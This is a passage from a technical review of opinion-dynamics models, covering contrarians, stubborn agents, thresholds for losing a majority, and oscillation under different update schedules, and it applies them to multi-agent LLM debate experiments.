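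A single contrarian in model 2 has no other contrarian to oppose, so the group is an ordinary voter model and becomes unanimous. In the other two models, Masuda found that with one contrarian, every split among the conformists is about equally likely in the long run. A large majority can still form, but it does not last, and the contrarian usually holds the opposite opinion because it keeps leaving the larger camp.

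The claim that any share of contrarians removes the majority is thus accurate only for a very large population. Khalil and Toral (2018), in *The noisy voter model under the influence of contrarians*, give the boundaries for finite groups. With occasional contrarians, a group of N agents spends most of its time near one consensus or the other if a is below 1/(N + 1), and around an even split if a is above it. The boundary is about 2% for 50 agents and about 0.1% for 1,000.

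When conformists copy individuals, the number of fixed contrarians needed to remove a stable majority doesn't grow with the size of the group. Khalil and Toral show that four are enough to keep the conformists from gathering near either consensus, and that two or three are enough if the contrarians revise as often as everyone else. Four contrarians therefore eventually prevent a lasting majority even in a population of a million. If the conformists instead follow majorities in groups of three, it takes about 167,000 contrarians in a population of that size.

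An even split also requires that neither option has an advantage. Pradhan and colleagues study agents that consult several others and, if these disagree, give more weight to supporters of one option. If agents consult two others and weight the two sides 60 to 40, the equation with 10% contrarians leads to 68% support for the favoured option, whatever the group believed at the start. Contrarians remove this majority completely only if they make up exactly half of the population.

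### Fixed neighbours and the majority-vote model

The thresholds above assume that agents see everyone or a fresh random sample. In the majority-vote model, agents keep the same neighbours on a network and choose either opinion with equal probability if their neighbours are tied. The probability of siding with the minority, which *Phase transitions in the majority-vote model with two types of noises* (2015) calls *q*, corresponds to *a*.

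de Oliveira (1992), in *Isotropic majority-vote model on a square lattice*, simulated agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours, and estimated the threshold at 0.075, give or take 0.001. Agents that consulted four random others instead would obey the equation for groups of four, which has a threshold of 0.167. Keeping the same neighbours therefore cuts the tolerable share of contrarians by more than half. On a grid, dissenters that happen to be next to one another can support each other, whereas reshuffling scatters them among the majority.

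The majority also disappears more abruptly on a grid than in a reshuffled population. De Oliveira found that the majority there follows the same laws near the threshold as the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet whose atoms interact only with their neighbours. Halving the distance to the threshold reduces the majority's lead by about 8% on the grid, compared with about 29% in a reshuffled population, so the lead on a grid can still be large when a few more contrarians would remove it. *Phase transition in the majority-vote model on the Archimedean lattices* (2016) found the same laws on eleven regular tilings of the plane, which suggests that they do not depend on the details of the grid.

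If agents are arranged in a line, even a few contrarians are enough to remove a stable majority. *Phase transition in the majority rule model with the nonconformist agents* (2023) compares groups of four on three kinds of network. There is a threshold below which the majority survives if everyone can meet everyone, and another on a square grid, but none on a line. A block of dissenters on a line touches the majority only at its two ends, however long it is, so long blocks shrink no faster than short ones. Contrarians therefore keep creating blocks that break up the majority.

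Opposition can also be a property of pairs of agents instead of individual agents. In *Ferromagnetic and spin-glass-like transition in the majority vote model* (2020), some pairs imitate each other and others oppose each other. In simulations with little random noise, some populations formed a majority. Others entered a state like a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms settle in fixed but disorderly directions. Their agents' opinions fit those of the agents around them, but no opinion had a majority across the whole population.

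This frozen disagreement can also arise on a sparse random network if every agent is a contrarian and seldom makes an error. As conformists replace contrarians, it soon gives way to ordinary disorder, and a majority returns once contrarians are rare. A collective opinion near zero can therefore mean either that agents keep changing their minds or that they hardly ever do.

### Opposition that depends on the size of the majority

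The contrarians so far oppose a narrow majority as readily as a unanimous one. Galam (2026), in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics*, drops this assumption for groups of three. An agent opposes a unanimous group with probability u and a group split two to one with probability d. (Galam writes these as c₃,₀ and c₂,₁.) The share of A supporters after a round is

p′ = (1 − u)p³ + 3(1 − d)p²(1 − p) + 3d p(1 − p)² + u(1 − p)³

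At an even split, the slope is 1.5(1 − u − d), so a majority survives only if u + d is below 1/3. If u and d are equal, the threshold for each is again 1/6. If they differ, the same 20% rate of opposition can lead to three different outcomes.

| Contrarians oppose | u | d | Where an initial majority for A ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every majority | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Only unanimous groups | 0.2 | 0 | 79% |
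| Only groups split two to one | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |

In the last case unanimity is absorbing again, because no one opposes a unanimous group. Agents that argue when opinion is divided but give in when everyone else agrees can therefore delay consensus without preventing it. If d rises above 1/3, unanimity remains absorbing, but the population moves away from it because a small minority grows by a factor of 3d in each round. The population ends up near an even split, much like Redner's vacillating voters.

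Contrarians who oppose only unanimous groups have less effect when groups are larger, because larger groups are less often unanimous. In *The impact of social noise on the majority rule model* (2023), all members of a group act as contrarians together with a certain probability, and they then switch opinion only if they were unanimous. According to the equations, the probability needed to remove a stable majority is 25% for groups of three and 58% for groups of five. The threshold for groups of five can exceed one half because only one in 16 such groups is unanimous when the population is evenly split, so groups acting as contrarians rarely switch.

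## How contrarians differ from random error and from agents who never change

Suppose a group of 50 agents settles near a split of 45 for A and 5 for B. If the rest of the group strictly follows the majority, five fixed contrarians would produce this split. So would five stubborn supporters of B, or ten agents that toss a coin at every update, because on average half of those ten choose B.

The remedy depends on why the five agents dissent. Reducing the randomness in the LLM's sampling may stop agents from choosing at random, but it does nothing about agents that reliably oppose the majority. Adding five stubborn supporters of A would offset five stubborn supporters of B, but it would not stop contrarians from opposing the majority. If the other 45 agents switched to B, five contrarians would move to A, leaving a 45–5 split in favor of B, whereas five stubborn supporters of B would make the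 vote unanimous.

### Random error and occasional opposition

*Majority-vote model on random graphs* defines the noise in the majority-vote model by the same rule as occasional opposition, so the two have the same averaged equation and threshold.

An agent that tosses a coin in a share r of its updates lands on the minority side in half of those updates, so coin tosses fit the same equation with a = r/2. For example, r = 0.2 is equivalent to a = 0.1. *Entropy production as tool for characterizing nonequilibrium phase transitions* (2018) describes the majority-vote model this way, as a magnet in contact with one heat source at zero temperature, where an atom always follows its neighbours, and another at infinite temperature, where it points in a random direction. The thresholds in *Phase transitions in the majority-vote model with two types of noises* also differ by a factor of two. If agents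 consult four random others, the majority disappears when they oppose it in 1/6 of updates or choose at random in 1/3.

The equivalence applies to each answer as well as to the average. For agents with an S-shaped response curve, opposing the majority with probability a multiplies tanh(βm) by 1 − 2a, and answering at random with probability r multiplies it by 1 − r. If r = 2a, the curves are identical, and no one can tell from the agents' answers whether they oppose the majority on purpose or answer at random. The two differ only if particular agents have fixed roles, or if agents ignore a divided list.

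### When the same agents always oppose

Five fixed contrarians among 50 agents freeze the group at 45–5, while occasional contrarians at a rate of 10% keep it fluctuating around that split. Any number of fixed contrarians up to 24 produces a frozen split, provided that the group is fully connected and every agent always follows or always opposes the majority. With occasional contrarians, an agent's answer differs from its previous one 18% of the time, so about nine agents change sides in every 50 updates, indefinitely.

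Fixing which agents are contrarians can also change the size of the majority. Galam argues in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* that fixed and occasional contrarians lead to the same equation for groups of three, which would give both a threshold of 1/6. This would be correct if each agent consulted three others, but members of Galam's groups count their own votes. When the other two members disagree with each other, the agent's own vote decides the majority, so a conformist keeps its opinion and a contrarian switches. Fixed contrarians are mostly on the minority side, so this switching keeps moving some of them back to the majority.

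To find the threshold for fixed contrarians, let p_c and p_a be the shares of conformists and contrarians on A, and p the share of the whole population. These stop changing when

p_c = p²/[p² + (1 − p)²] and p_a = (1 − p²)/[1 + 2p(1 − p)]

If the share of all agents holding the leading opinion (p) is one percentage point above an even split, the share among non-contrarians (p_c) is two points above it and the share among contrarians (p_a) is two thirds of a point below. The lead can sustain itself if 2(1 − a) − (2/3)a is more than 1, so the fraction of contrarians, a, must be below 3/8, or 37.5%. With 20% contrarians, a majority of about 81% persists if the same agents are always contrarians, but no majority persists if agents act as contrarians only occasionally.

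Simulations are consistent with this. *Person-Situation Debate Revisited* (Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron, 2017) reports that Stauffer and Sá Martins simulated Galam's model with both kinds of contrarian and found a much higher threshold for the fixed kind.

### Agents that react only to a unanimous panel

The q-voter model separates contrarians from coin-tossers because its agents ignore divided opinion. At each update, a randomly picked agent consults a panel of q others. If the panel is unanimous, a conformist adopts its opinion and a contrarian adopts the opposite. If the panel is divided, both keep the opinion they had. An agent making an independent choice tosses a coin whatever the panel holds. (Papers on the majority-vote model use q for the noise, but here it is the number of agents on the panel.)

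Nyczka, Sznajd-Weron and Cisło (2012), in *Phase transitions in the q-voter model with two types of stochastic driving*, calculated how much of each kind of nonconformity a large, fully connected group can tolerate. Suppose first that agents act as contrarians with probability a. Support for A rises by one if the picked agent is on B and either conforms to a panel that is all A or opposes a panel that is all B. It falls by one in the mirror-image cases. The expected change per update is therefore

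(1 − a)[(1 − p)p^q − p(1 − p)^q] + a[(1 − p)^(q+1) − p^(q+1)]

At an even split this is zero. If A has a small lead, so that p = ½ + ε, the first bracket is about 2(q − 1)ε/2^q and the second about −2(q + 1)ε/2^q. The lead grows if (1 − a)(q − 1) is larger than a(q + 1), so the contrarian threshold is

a_c = (q − 1)/(2q)

If agents instead choose independently with probability r, the second term becomes r(1 − 2p)/2, which is −rε. The lead grows if (1 − r)(q − 1)/2^(q−1) is larger than r, which gives the threshold

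r_c = (q − 1)/(q − 1 + 2^(q−1))

| Panel size q | Contrarian threshold | Threshold for independent choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

With a panel of one, the model is the voter model, which has no majority force to counteract contrarians or coin-tossers. As panels grow, the thresholds diverge because unanimous panels become rarer. When the population is evenly split, a panel of two agrees half the time and a panel of five only one time in 16. Conformists then rarely act, but coin-tossers act as often as before and soon outweigh them. Contrarians change their opinion only when they already agree with a unanimous panel, which requires q + 1 agents with the same opinion, so larger panels reduce their effect even more than that of conformists.

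(Nyczka and colleagues remark that the two kinds of nonconformity give the same result at q = 2. This refers to another version of their model, which measures contrarian updates relative to conformist ones. The threshold of 25% contrarian to 75% conformist updates then counts as 1/3.)

Contrarians and independent choice also differ in how the majority disappears. It always shrinks gradually to nothing as contrarians become more common, but with independent choice and panels of more than five, it collapses suddenly. For panels of seven, the formula puts the threshold at 8.6% random updates, but in Nyczka and colleagues' equation an existing majority survives until the rate reaches about 12%. It then drops from roughly 82% to an even split and does not return until the rate is back below 8.6%. In a simulation of 200 agents at 11.1%, the group kept jumping between a majority for A, a majority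 for B and an even split. To restore a majority after raising sampling randomness slightly too far, an operator may therefore have to reduce it well below the level at which the majority was lost.

### What fixed roles change in the q-voter model

In a fully connected q-voter group, fixing the roles of contrarians changes neither the threshold nor the overall majority. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron show that the shares of the two types on A are

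conformists: p^q/[p^q + (1 − p)^q]

contrarians: (1 − p)^q/[p^q + (1 − p)^q]

With panels of two and 10% contrarians, 89% of the population ends up on A whether the roles are fixed or occasional. But when the roles are fixed, 98% of the conformists are on A and 98% of the contrarians are on B. Larger panels bring the population closer to the frozen split.

The same 89% majority also appears if 20% of the agents always toss coins, or if 10% are stubborn supporters of B. The size of the majority is therefore weak evidence of its cause, and finding the cause requires looking at the individual agents.

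Fixing the roles matters much more for independent choice. Near an even split, the share of conformists holding an opinion changes q times as fast as the share of all agents holding it, where q is the panel size. Permanent coin-tossers add nothing to a lead, so if they make up a share r of the agents, a majority survives when (1 − r)q is above 1. The threshold for r is therefore (q − 1)/q. For panels of five this is 80%, compared with 20% if any agent may toss a coin. The threshold is higher with fixed roles because an agent that always conforms keeps its opinion while it waits for a unanimous panel. An occasional coin toss would erase that opinion, which takes a long time to restore when panels are large. Fixing the roles also makes the majority shrink gradually for every panel size, so the sudden collapse disappears.

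Fixing the roles of contrarians also helps the majority on networks. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2022), in *Pair approximation for the q-voter models with quenched disorder on networks*, used an approximation that tracks pairs of linked agents. For occasional contrarians and panels of two, their formula gives a threshold of 11% if agents have four neighbours on average, 16% with six and 21% with twelve, compared with 25% if everyone can meet everyone. For fixed contrarians, the threshold is above 25% on sparse networks and falls towards 25% as links are added. Conformists also agree among themselves more than contrarians do on a network, whereas the two types agree equally in a fully connected group. Simulations confirmed that fixed roles help the majority, both on networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours and on networks with a few highly connected hubs.

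These results are for two options. *Switching from a continuous to discontinuous phase transition under the quenched disorder* (2021) reports that with three or more, fixed contrarians can make the majority disappear abruptly where occasional ones do not. This surprised physicists because fixed differences between agents usually make such transitions more gradual. Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron (2025), in *When Heterogeneity Drives Hysteresis*, found the same abrupt change on sparse networks, so it does not require everyone to meet everyone.

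Independent choice also disrupts consensus more when there are more options. *Discontinuous phase transitions in the multi-state noisy q-voter model* (Nowak, Stoń and Sznajd-Weron, 2020) finds that an even division among s options becomes stable once the rate of independent choice, r, exceeds (q − 1)/(q − 1 + s^(q−1)), where q is the panel size. For panels of two, the threshold is 33% with two options, 25% with three and 17% with five. With three or more options, the transition is abrupt for every panel size above one. Fixing each agent's role makes the transition less abrupt, but not gradual.

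### Stubborn agents

Physicists call stubborn agents zealots, although the earliest zealots were only biased towards one option. Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* describes a zealot that can copy a neighbour but keeps returning to its favoured option by itself. If the other agents follow the voter model on an infinite line or square grid, the zealot eventually wins them all over. In three dimensions its influence fades with distance, because tracing a distant agent's opinion back through the agents it was copied from may never lead to the zealot.

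If all the stubborn agents in a finite voter-model group support the same option, the whole group always adopts it eventually, because unanimity for that option is the only state the group cannot leave. If one agent in 50 is stubborn, average support for the other option takes about 50 updates per agent to fall to 37% of its starting value. With five stubborn agents in 50, it takes about ten updates per agent.

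Two opposed camps prevent consensus. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, show that the average collective opinion settles at

m = (Z_A − Z_B)/(Z_A + Z_B)

where Z_A and Z_B are the numbers of stubborn agents on each side. Three for A and one for B give 75% support for A on average, in a group of 50 or of a million. The size of the fluctuations also depends on the number of stubborn agents and not on the size of the population. With one on each side, every split is equally likely in the long run. With eight on each side, a large population typically strays to about 62–38.

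Equal numbers of stubborn agents, or zealots, on each side can affect the rest of the group exactly as random error does. If a group of 50 has two zealots for A and two for B, an ordinary voter-model agent copies one of these four about 8% of the time and is equally likely to get A or B, as if it had tossed a coin. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) likewise describes balanced zealots as an effective noise, and finds that they remove the state in which the group spends most of its time near consensus.

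Agents that follow majorities are harder to move. Mobilia (2015), in *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots*, found that when two equal camps of agents who never change are below a critical size, the other agents keep switching between all supporting one side and all supporting the other. If one camp is larger, most of the other agents end up on its side. Above the critical size, support instead fluctuates around a single value. The formula for permanent coin-tossers also applies to equal camps, because coin-tossers divide evenly between the options too. For panels of two, it puts the critical size of the two camps combined at half the population.

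A single camp needs a critical mass to win quickly. With panels of two and a large majority for A, the equations give a limit of 3 − 2√2, or about 17% stubborn supporters of B. Just below it, A keeps about 71% of the population for a very long time, although in a finite group chance eventually lets B win. Just above it, the entire population soon moves to B. The same share of occasional contrarians would leave A with 78%. Contrarians can take a majority away, but they cannot hand it to the other side for good. (Later sections take up LLM agents that behave stubbornly.)

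### Are contrarians a kind of thermal noise?

Physicists often treat any disagreement with the majority as thermal noise. For example, *Exact solution of the isotropic majority-vote model on complete graphs* (2016) interprets the noise in the majority-vote model as an effective temperature. Galam rejected this analogy for contrarians in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* (July 2026), arguing that they make a group's history irreversible.

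The argument rests on detailed balance. A process has this property if, in the long run, every change occurs as often as its reverse, so that a recording would look the same played backwards. The usual models of a magnet at a fixed temperature have this property. One way to check for it is Kolmogorov's cycle condition, which requires the transition probabilities around every closed loop of states to have the same product in both directions. A process that meets this condition has a long-run distribution that satisfies detailed balance.

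Galam examines three agents that follow their own majority with probability 1 − a and oppose it with probability a. According to the paper, this process violates detailed balance whether the agents revise together or one at a time, but satisfies Kolmogorov's condition when they revise one at a time. Under the usual definitions, the two claims about one-at-a-time revision contradict each other.

They are compatible only because Galam tests detailed balance against a distribution in which the three opinions are statistically independent. Reshuffling makes the opinions independent at the start of each round in Galam's model, but three agents that stay together and revise one at a time become correlated. The paper mentions their actual long-run distribution without deriving it, but the derivation is short. A given agent dissents from a unanimous trio with probability a/3 and rejoins the others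 with probability (1 − a)/3. Each unanimous state must therefore be (1 − a)/a times as likely as each divided one. At a = 0.1 the ratio is nine, and the trio is unanimous 75% of the time. Under this distribution, each change happens as often as its reverse, so one-at-a-time updating is reversible in the ordinary sense.

The result for simultaneous updating is stronger. Galam follows a loop from one A supporter to two, then to none, and back to one. The products of the transition probabilities in the two directions differ by a factor of [a/(1 − a)]², which is 1/81 at a = 0.1. No distribution can satisfy detailed balance under these conditions, so the process is irreversible. Galam correctly concludes that it is not equivalent to a magnet at a fixed temperature.

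But irreversibility does not distinguish contrarians from random error. If the three agents instead tossed coins in a share 2a of their updates, the transition probabilities and the loop would be the same. *Entropy production in the majority-vote model* found that ordinary noise can make the model irreversible even when agents with fixed neighbours revise one at a time. *Exact solution of the isotropic majority-vote model on complete graphs* shows that the model is reversible in a fully connected group, where detailed balance holds. When identical agents see everyone and revise one at a time, support for A can change by at most one per update, so in the long run every step up is matched by a step down. This applies to any response curve, including that of the LLM agents in the 50-agent experiment.

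Fixed contrarians can make a sequence of opinion changes look different forwards and backwards, even when agents revise one at a time. Suppose a conformist and a contrarian watch only each other and both start on A. The contrarian switches to B, the conformist follows, the contrarian returns to A, and the conformist follows again. In reverse, the conformist would switch away and the contrarian would follow. Seeing this difference in a log requires knowing which agent is which.

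### What an agent log must record

Distinguishing contrarians from random error and from agents who never change requires a log of every update, not just a running total of votes. Each entry must record the agent's permanent identity, its position beforehand, the exact list it saw, its answer, and whether others revised at the same time. The log must include updates in which the agent kept its position, because otherwise agents who never change would not appear in it.

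With these data, one can plot a response curve for each agent. The curve rises for a conformist and falls for a contrarian. It is flat near zero or one for a stubborn agent, and flat near one half for an agent that always chooses at random.

A normal run may not contain the varied lists this requires, because in a group that stays at 45–5, every agent always sees a majority for A. The experimenter therefore also has to show each agent some lists with a majority for B, and leave those answers out of the group's count.

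Repeated trials distinguish agents with fixed roles from those that dissent only occasionally. If every agent opposes the majority 10% of the time, the chance that a given agent does so four times in a row is 1 in 10,000. Even among 50 agents, the chance that at least one dissents in all of four chosen trials is only 0.5%. An agent that always chooses by coin toss would dissent all four times with a probability of 1 in 16, so distinguishing it from a fixed contrarian takes more trials, though ten are usually enough.

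If agents respond only to unanimity, divided lists help distinguish an occasional contrarian from an agent that sometimes picks a side at random. When the list is divided, the contrarian keeps its previous position, while the other agent sometimes changes sides. The log must include each agent's position before the update to show this difference.

The agents in the 50-agent experiment were identical and had no memory, so none of them could have a fixed role. Their answers alone are not enough to tell occasional opposition from random error. Measuring the response curve again with less randomness in the sampling might distinguish the two. The dissent should shrink if it came from random sampling, and persist or grow if the LLM tends to oppose what it sees.

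## When a population oscillates instead of settling

If a large, well-mixed group revises one agent at a time, contrarians alone cannot make it cycle, however many there are, even though they turn against whichever majority forms. A regular cycle needs something more, such as agents that revise at the same time, agents that react to old information, or contrarians that watch different agents from the ones conformists watch.

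For agents with the S-shaped response curve, the collective opinion changes at the rate

dm/dt = −m + (1 − 2a)tanh(βm)

where t counts updates per agent. The right-hand side depends only on m, so a group at m = 0.3 always moves in the same direction. In a cycle, it would have to pass 0.3 once going up and once coming down. The group can therefore only move steadily towards a resting point, which is a majority if a is below the contrarian threshold and an even split if a is above it. Even a group consisting entirely of contrarians settles at an even split. Fixing the roles changes nothing, because both types respond to the same m and their separate equations add up to this one.

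A finite group also fluctuates by chance around its resting point. The 50-agent experiment used identical, memoryless agents that saw an up-to-date list and revised one at a time, so the erratic swings of the GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku groups must have been chance fluctuations, not a cycle.

### When all agents revise at once

Two conformists are enough to produce a cycle if they revise at the same time. Suppose one holds A, the other holds B, and each adopts the other's position. They keep swapping positions and never agree. If either revised first, they would agree immediately.

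Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, recorded oscillation in LLM agents. They gave each GPT-3.5 agent a number between 0 and 100 and showed it the other agents' numbers every round. They asked the group to reach a common number but didn't say how. Most agents moved to the average, and most groups agreed. But in one example, two agents kept adopting each other's number for the whole run. Pairs could also oscillate when the prompt made both agents "suggestible".

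Ten suggestible agents often agreed without oscillating. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' tendency to choose numbers where the majority already was. Averaging would have a similar effect. If each of n agents moves to the average of the others, the gap between any two agents changes sign every round and shrinks by a factor of n − 1. The factor is 9 for ten agents but 1 for two, so two agents would swap numbers forever.

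Conformists on a network can also keep switching positions. If four of them sit in a ring with positions A, B, A, B and update simultaneously, each disagrees with both neighbours, so all four switch in every round. If they update one at a time and keep their position when their neighbours are tied, they all end up with the position the first agent switches to.

In a fully connected group, the same kind of swap can leave the totals unchanged. Suppose 50 strict conformists start at 25–25. Each sees 24 agents on its own side and 25 on the opposite side, so all 50 switch every round and the count stays at 25–25. This pattern is fragile. At 26–24, every agent sees a majority for the same option and the group becomes unanimous. Agents with a smooth response curve would also disrupt the pattern, because they would answer almost at random when they see 25 against 24.

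For the majority itself to keep alternating in a well-mixed group, most of the agents must be contrarians. If everyone revises at once, the lead after each round is

m′ = (1 − 2a)tanh(βm)

Near an even split, each round multiplies the lead by (1 − 2a)β. This number is negative if a is above one half, so the lead changes sides every round. The alternation lasts only if the number is below −1, which requires

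a > ½(1 + 1/β)

The threshold for sustained oscillation is 75% contrarians for β = 2 and 67% for β = 3. In Galam's groups of three, where the slope is 1.5, it is 5/6, or about 83%. Between 50% and that threshold, the majority changes sides every round but shrinks towards an even split. With 90% contrarians, support for A alternates between 85% and 15%. With 10% contrarians, the majority is the same size but stays on one side. Galam also finds that if agents oppose unanimous and divided groups at different rates, the two rates must add up to more than 5/3 for oscillation to persist, so each rate must exceed two-thirds.

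A designer can prevent this alternation and still run agents in parallel by letting only some of them revise in each round. If a random half revises each time, a small lead is multiplied by ½ + ½(1 − 2a)β per round, so lasting alternation requires (2a − 1)β to be above 3 instead of 1. A group of fifty contrarians with β = 2 would alternate if they all revised together, but would hover around an even split if only a random half revised in each round.

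Researchers often avoid oscillation by updating agents one at a time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) did this in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, where they compared networks of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents with the majority-vote model. They chose this schedule partly because simultaneous updating can cause persistent oscillations, which they regard as artefacts. This is reasonable for people, who rarely revise their opinions simultaneously. But in an LLM debate where all agents respond to the previous round simultaneously, the schedule is part of the system, and so is any oscillation it causes.

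### Synchronous and round-robin debate

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested both schedules on LLMs. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in 1,000 contested dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each LLM chose one of five verdicts and explained its choice. In synchronous debates, two LLMs answered at the same time, read each other's answers and answered again. In round-robin debates, the LLMs took turns, so later speakers saw the verdicts others had just given. A debate ended when all participants agreed, or after four rounds.

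In the synchronous debates, pairs agreed in the first round on 53% to 66% of dilemmas, and still disagreed after four rounds on 9% to 17%. Pairs agreed much more when they took turns, though the order mattered. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, compared with 40% when it answered first. When all three models took turns, they agreed on virtually every dilemma.

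Part of this difference arises in the first verdicts, which are independent in a synchronous debate, whereas the second speaker in a round-robin debate has already read the first speaker's verdict. The schedule also changed how readily the same LLM adopted another LLM's verdict. In synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. In the statistical model that Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted to all the debates, each time another LLM had given a verdict earlier in the same round, the odds of choosing that verdict were multiplied by 9.2 for GPT-4.1, 5.2 for Gemini and 1.0 for Claude. A response curve measured under one schedule may therefore fail to predict how a group behaves under the other.

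The experiment could not reveal a long cycle, because debates stopped at the first agreement and allowed at most three revisions. To see when swapping would matter, suppose two agents disagree and each independently adopts the other's verdict with probability c. If they answer at the same time, they agree only when exactly one switches, which has probability 2c(1 − c). This probability is 50% at c = 0.5 but falls to 18% at c = 0.9, when both usually switch. If they take turns, the next speaker agrees with probability c. A higher c therefore always helps when agents take turns, but can prevent agreement when they answer at the same time.

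Some of the debates loosely fit this pattern. When a new prompt gave consensus the same weight as correctness, Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all revised their verdicts more often. Failures to agree fell from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT-4.1, and from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. For Claude and Gemini, which already revised the most of the three, failures rose from 11.5% to 12.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. Llama 3.1 8B revised more often than any other LLM but failed to agree in 28% to 31% of its debates. Swapping verdicts could explain these results, but so could moving to a third verdict.

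The only known regular cycle among LLM agents occurred in the pairs in Chen and colleagues' experiment. None is known in larger groups or among agents choosing between two options. In the networks that Yazici and colleagues studied, disagreement typically shrank exponentially. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested eight LLMs and found that they sometimes moved away from the belief that a peer stated, which could contribute to cycles. But in simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, small drifts in one direction accumulated, and populations of several LLMs reached confident agreement. The lack of other recorded cycles is weak evidence that they don't occur, since many experiments update one agent at a time, stop at agreement or run for only a few rounds.

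### One conformist and one contrarian

The conformist and contrarian from the previous section watch only each other. They keep cycling through the same four states in the same order, whether they revise one at a time or both at once.

| Round | Conformist | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | B |
| 3 | B | A |
| 4 | A | A |

They agree every second round, on A one time and B the next. If a designer pairs an agent with a devil's advocate and ends the debate at the first agreement, the result may be a consensus that the devil's advocate would have abandoned in the next round. The cycle would continue even if the two took turns, and picking the next speaker at random would only make its timing irregular.

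Of the LLMs that Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest to behaving like this contrarian. Each LLM that had already given a verdict in a round roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one. But DeepSeek rarely changed its own verdict, which would tend to stop such a cycle.

Conformists alone cannot produce a cycle of four rounds if they all revise at once. *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist* (Haslegrave and Cannings, 2016) describes a theorem that Goles and Olivos proved independently of Poljak and Sůra. In any finite network where each agent adopts A if enough of its neighbours hold A, the group eventually either stops changing or alternates between two patterns. The theorem requires symmetric influence, so if one agent counts another's opinion, the other must count its opinion in the same way.

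The proof relies on a score that cannot fall. For majority rule without ties, the score counts how many of each agent's neighbours previously held the agent's current opinion, summed over all agents. Each agent adopts the opinion most of its neighbours held in the last round, so its new opinion matches at least as many of theirs as its opinion from two rounds earlier does. Because influence is symmetric, the matches for those earlier opinions add up to the previous round's score. The score therefore rises until every agent repeats its opinion from two rounds before.

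A mixed pair breaks the symmetry, because the conformist counts the contrarian's opinion in favour of an option and the contrarian counts the conformist's opinion against it. The symmetry returns when every agent is a contrarian, so *Fixed Points and 2-Cycles of Synchronous Dynamic Coloring Processes on Trees* (2022) limits cycles to two rounds under both majority and minority rules.

Haslegrave and Cannings prove that a single contrarian in a network of conformists can lead to cycles of 2, 4, 5, 6 or 10 rounds if agents do not count their own opinions. If no two of the contrarian's neighbours are linked to each other, only cycles of 2 and 4 rounds are possible. Fully connected groups with any number of contrarians are also limited to cycles of 2 and 4 rounds, and a 4-round cycle requires equal numbers of contrarians and conformists. With 25 of each, a group can go from unanimity on A to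 an even split, then to unanimity on B, another even split and back to unanimity on A. If a conformist replaces one of the contrarians, a group that starts unanimous settles permanently into a 26–24 split.

The schedule can also create long cycles without any contrarians. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (2015) cites a result that networks of conformists can have cycles of any length if the conformists revise in fixed batches, one batch after another. An agent system might use batches to stay within a limit on simultaneous requests. Drawing new batches at random would remove the fixed order that these cycles depend on.

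Occasional errors can also break up a repeating pattern. Haslegrave and Cannings cite a proof that agents on a square grid whose opposite edges are joined spend almost all their time in consensus if they revise at the same time and follow the majority with only rare errors.

### Contrarians that watch only the conformists

A large group can cycle even if contrarians are a minority and agents revise one at a time. This can happen if fixed contrarians oppose the conformists but ignore one another, while the conformists respond to everybody. Touboul (2014), in *The hipster effect*, analyses a general model that includes this case. Let x be the average opinion of the conformists and y that of the contrarians. With time measured in updates per agent, the equations are

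dx/dt = −x + tanh(β[(1 − a)x + ay])

dy/dt = −y − tanh(β(1 − a)x)

The group's direction now depends on both x and y, so the same overall split can lead to a rise at one time and a fall at another.

Near an even split, tanh is almost equal to its argument, which gives the linear equations

dx/dt = [β(1 − a) − 1]x + βay

dy/dt = −β(1 − a)x − y

Their behaviour depends on two combinations of the coefficients, the trace and the determinant:

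trace = β(1 − a) − 2

determinant = 1 − β(1 − a) + β²a(1 − a)

If the square of the trace is less than four times the determinant, x and y spiral around the even split. They spiral outwards if the trace is positive, which requires β > 2/(1 − a). Touboul's conditions imply that a cycle can start this way only if contrarians make up more than 20% of the group.

This example is a new calculation from these equations, not a published result. With β = 3 and a = 0.3, the trace is 0.1 and the determinant is 0.79, so a small lead spirals outwards. The equations have no other resting point, and x and y cannot leave the range from −1 to 1, so the group must end up in a lasting cycle. When the conformists lean towards A, the contrarians move to B and gradually pull the conformists over. The contrarians then move to A, and the process reverses. A full cycle takes about eight updates per agent. Support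 for A swings between roughly two-thirds and one-third among the conformists, and between 58% and 42% in the whole group.

If the same contrarians opposed the majority of the whole group, the group would settle at a stable majority of about 63%, so the cycle depends on whose opinions the contrarians see. In a group of 50, chance fluctuations would be about as large as the cycle and could hide it. A steeper response curve can also restore a stable majority. When β is above about 4.1, the equations have an equilibrium in which the conformists keep their majority despite the contrarians.

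An agent system would have this structure if critics read only the proposers' answers while the proposers read everything. No known study has tested such a group for cycles. If a cycle appeared, letting the critics read each other's positions would be a simple change to try.

### When agents act on old information

Touboul's best-known result concerns delay, where agents revise one at a time but see the group as it was some time earlier. Contrarians may then keep moving away from a majority after it has disappeared. This creates the opposite majority, which they later move away from too. Agents that each try to be different therefore end up making the same choice at the same time, which Touboul calls the hipster effect.

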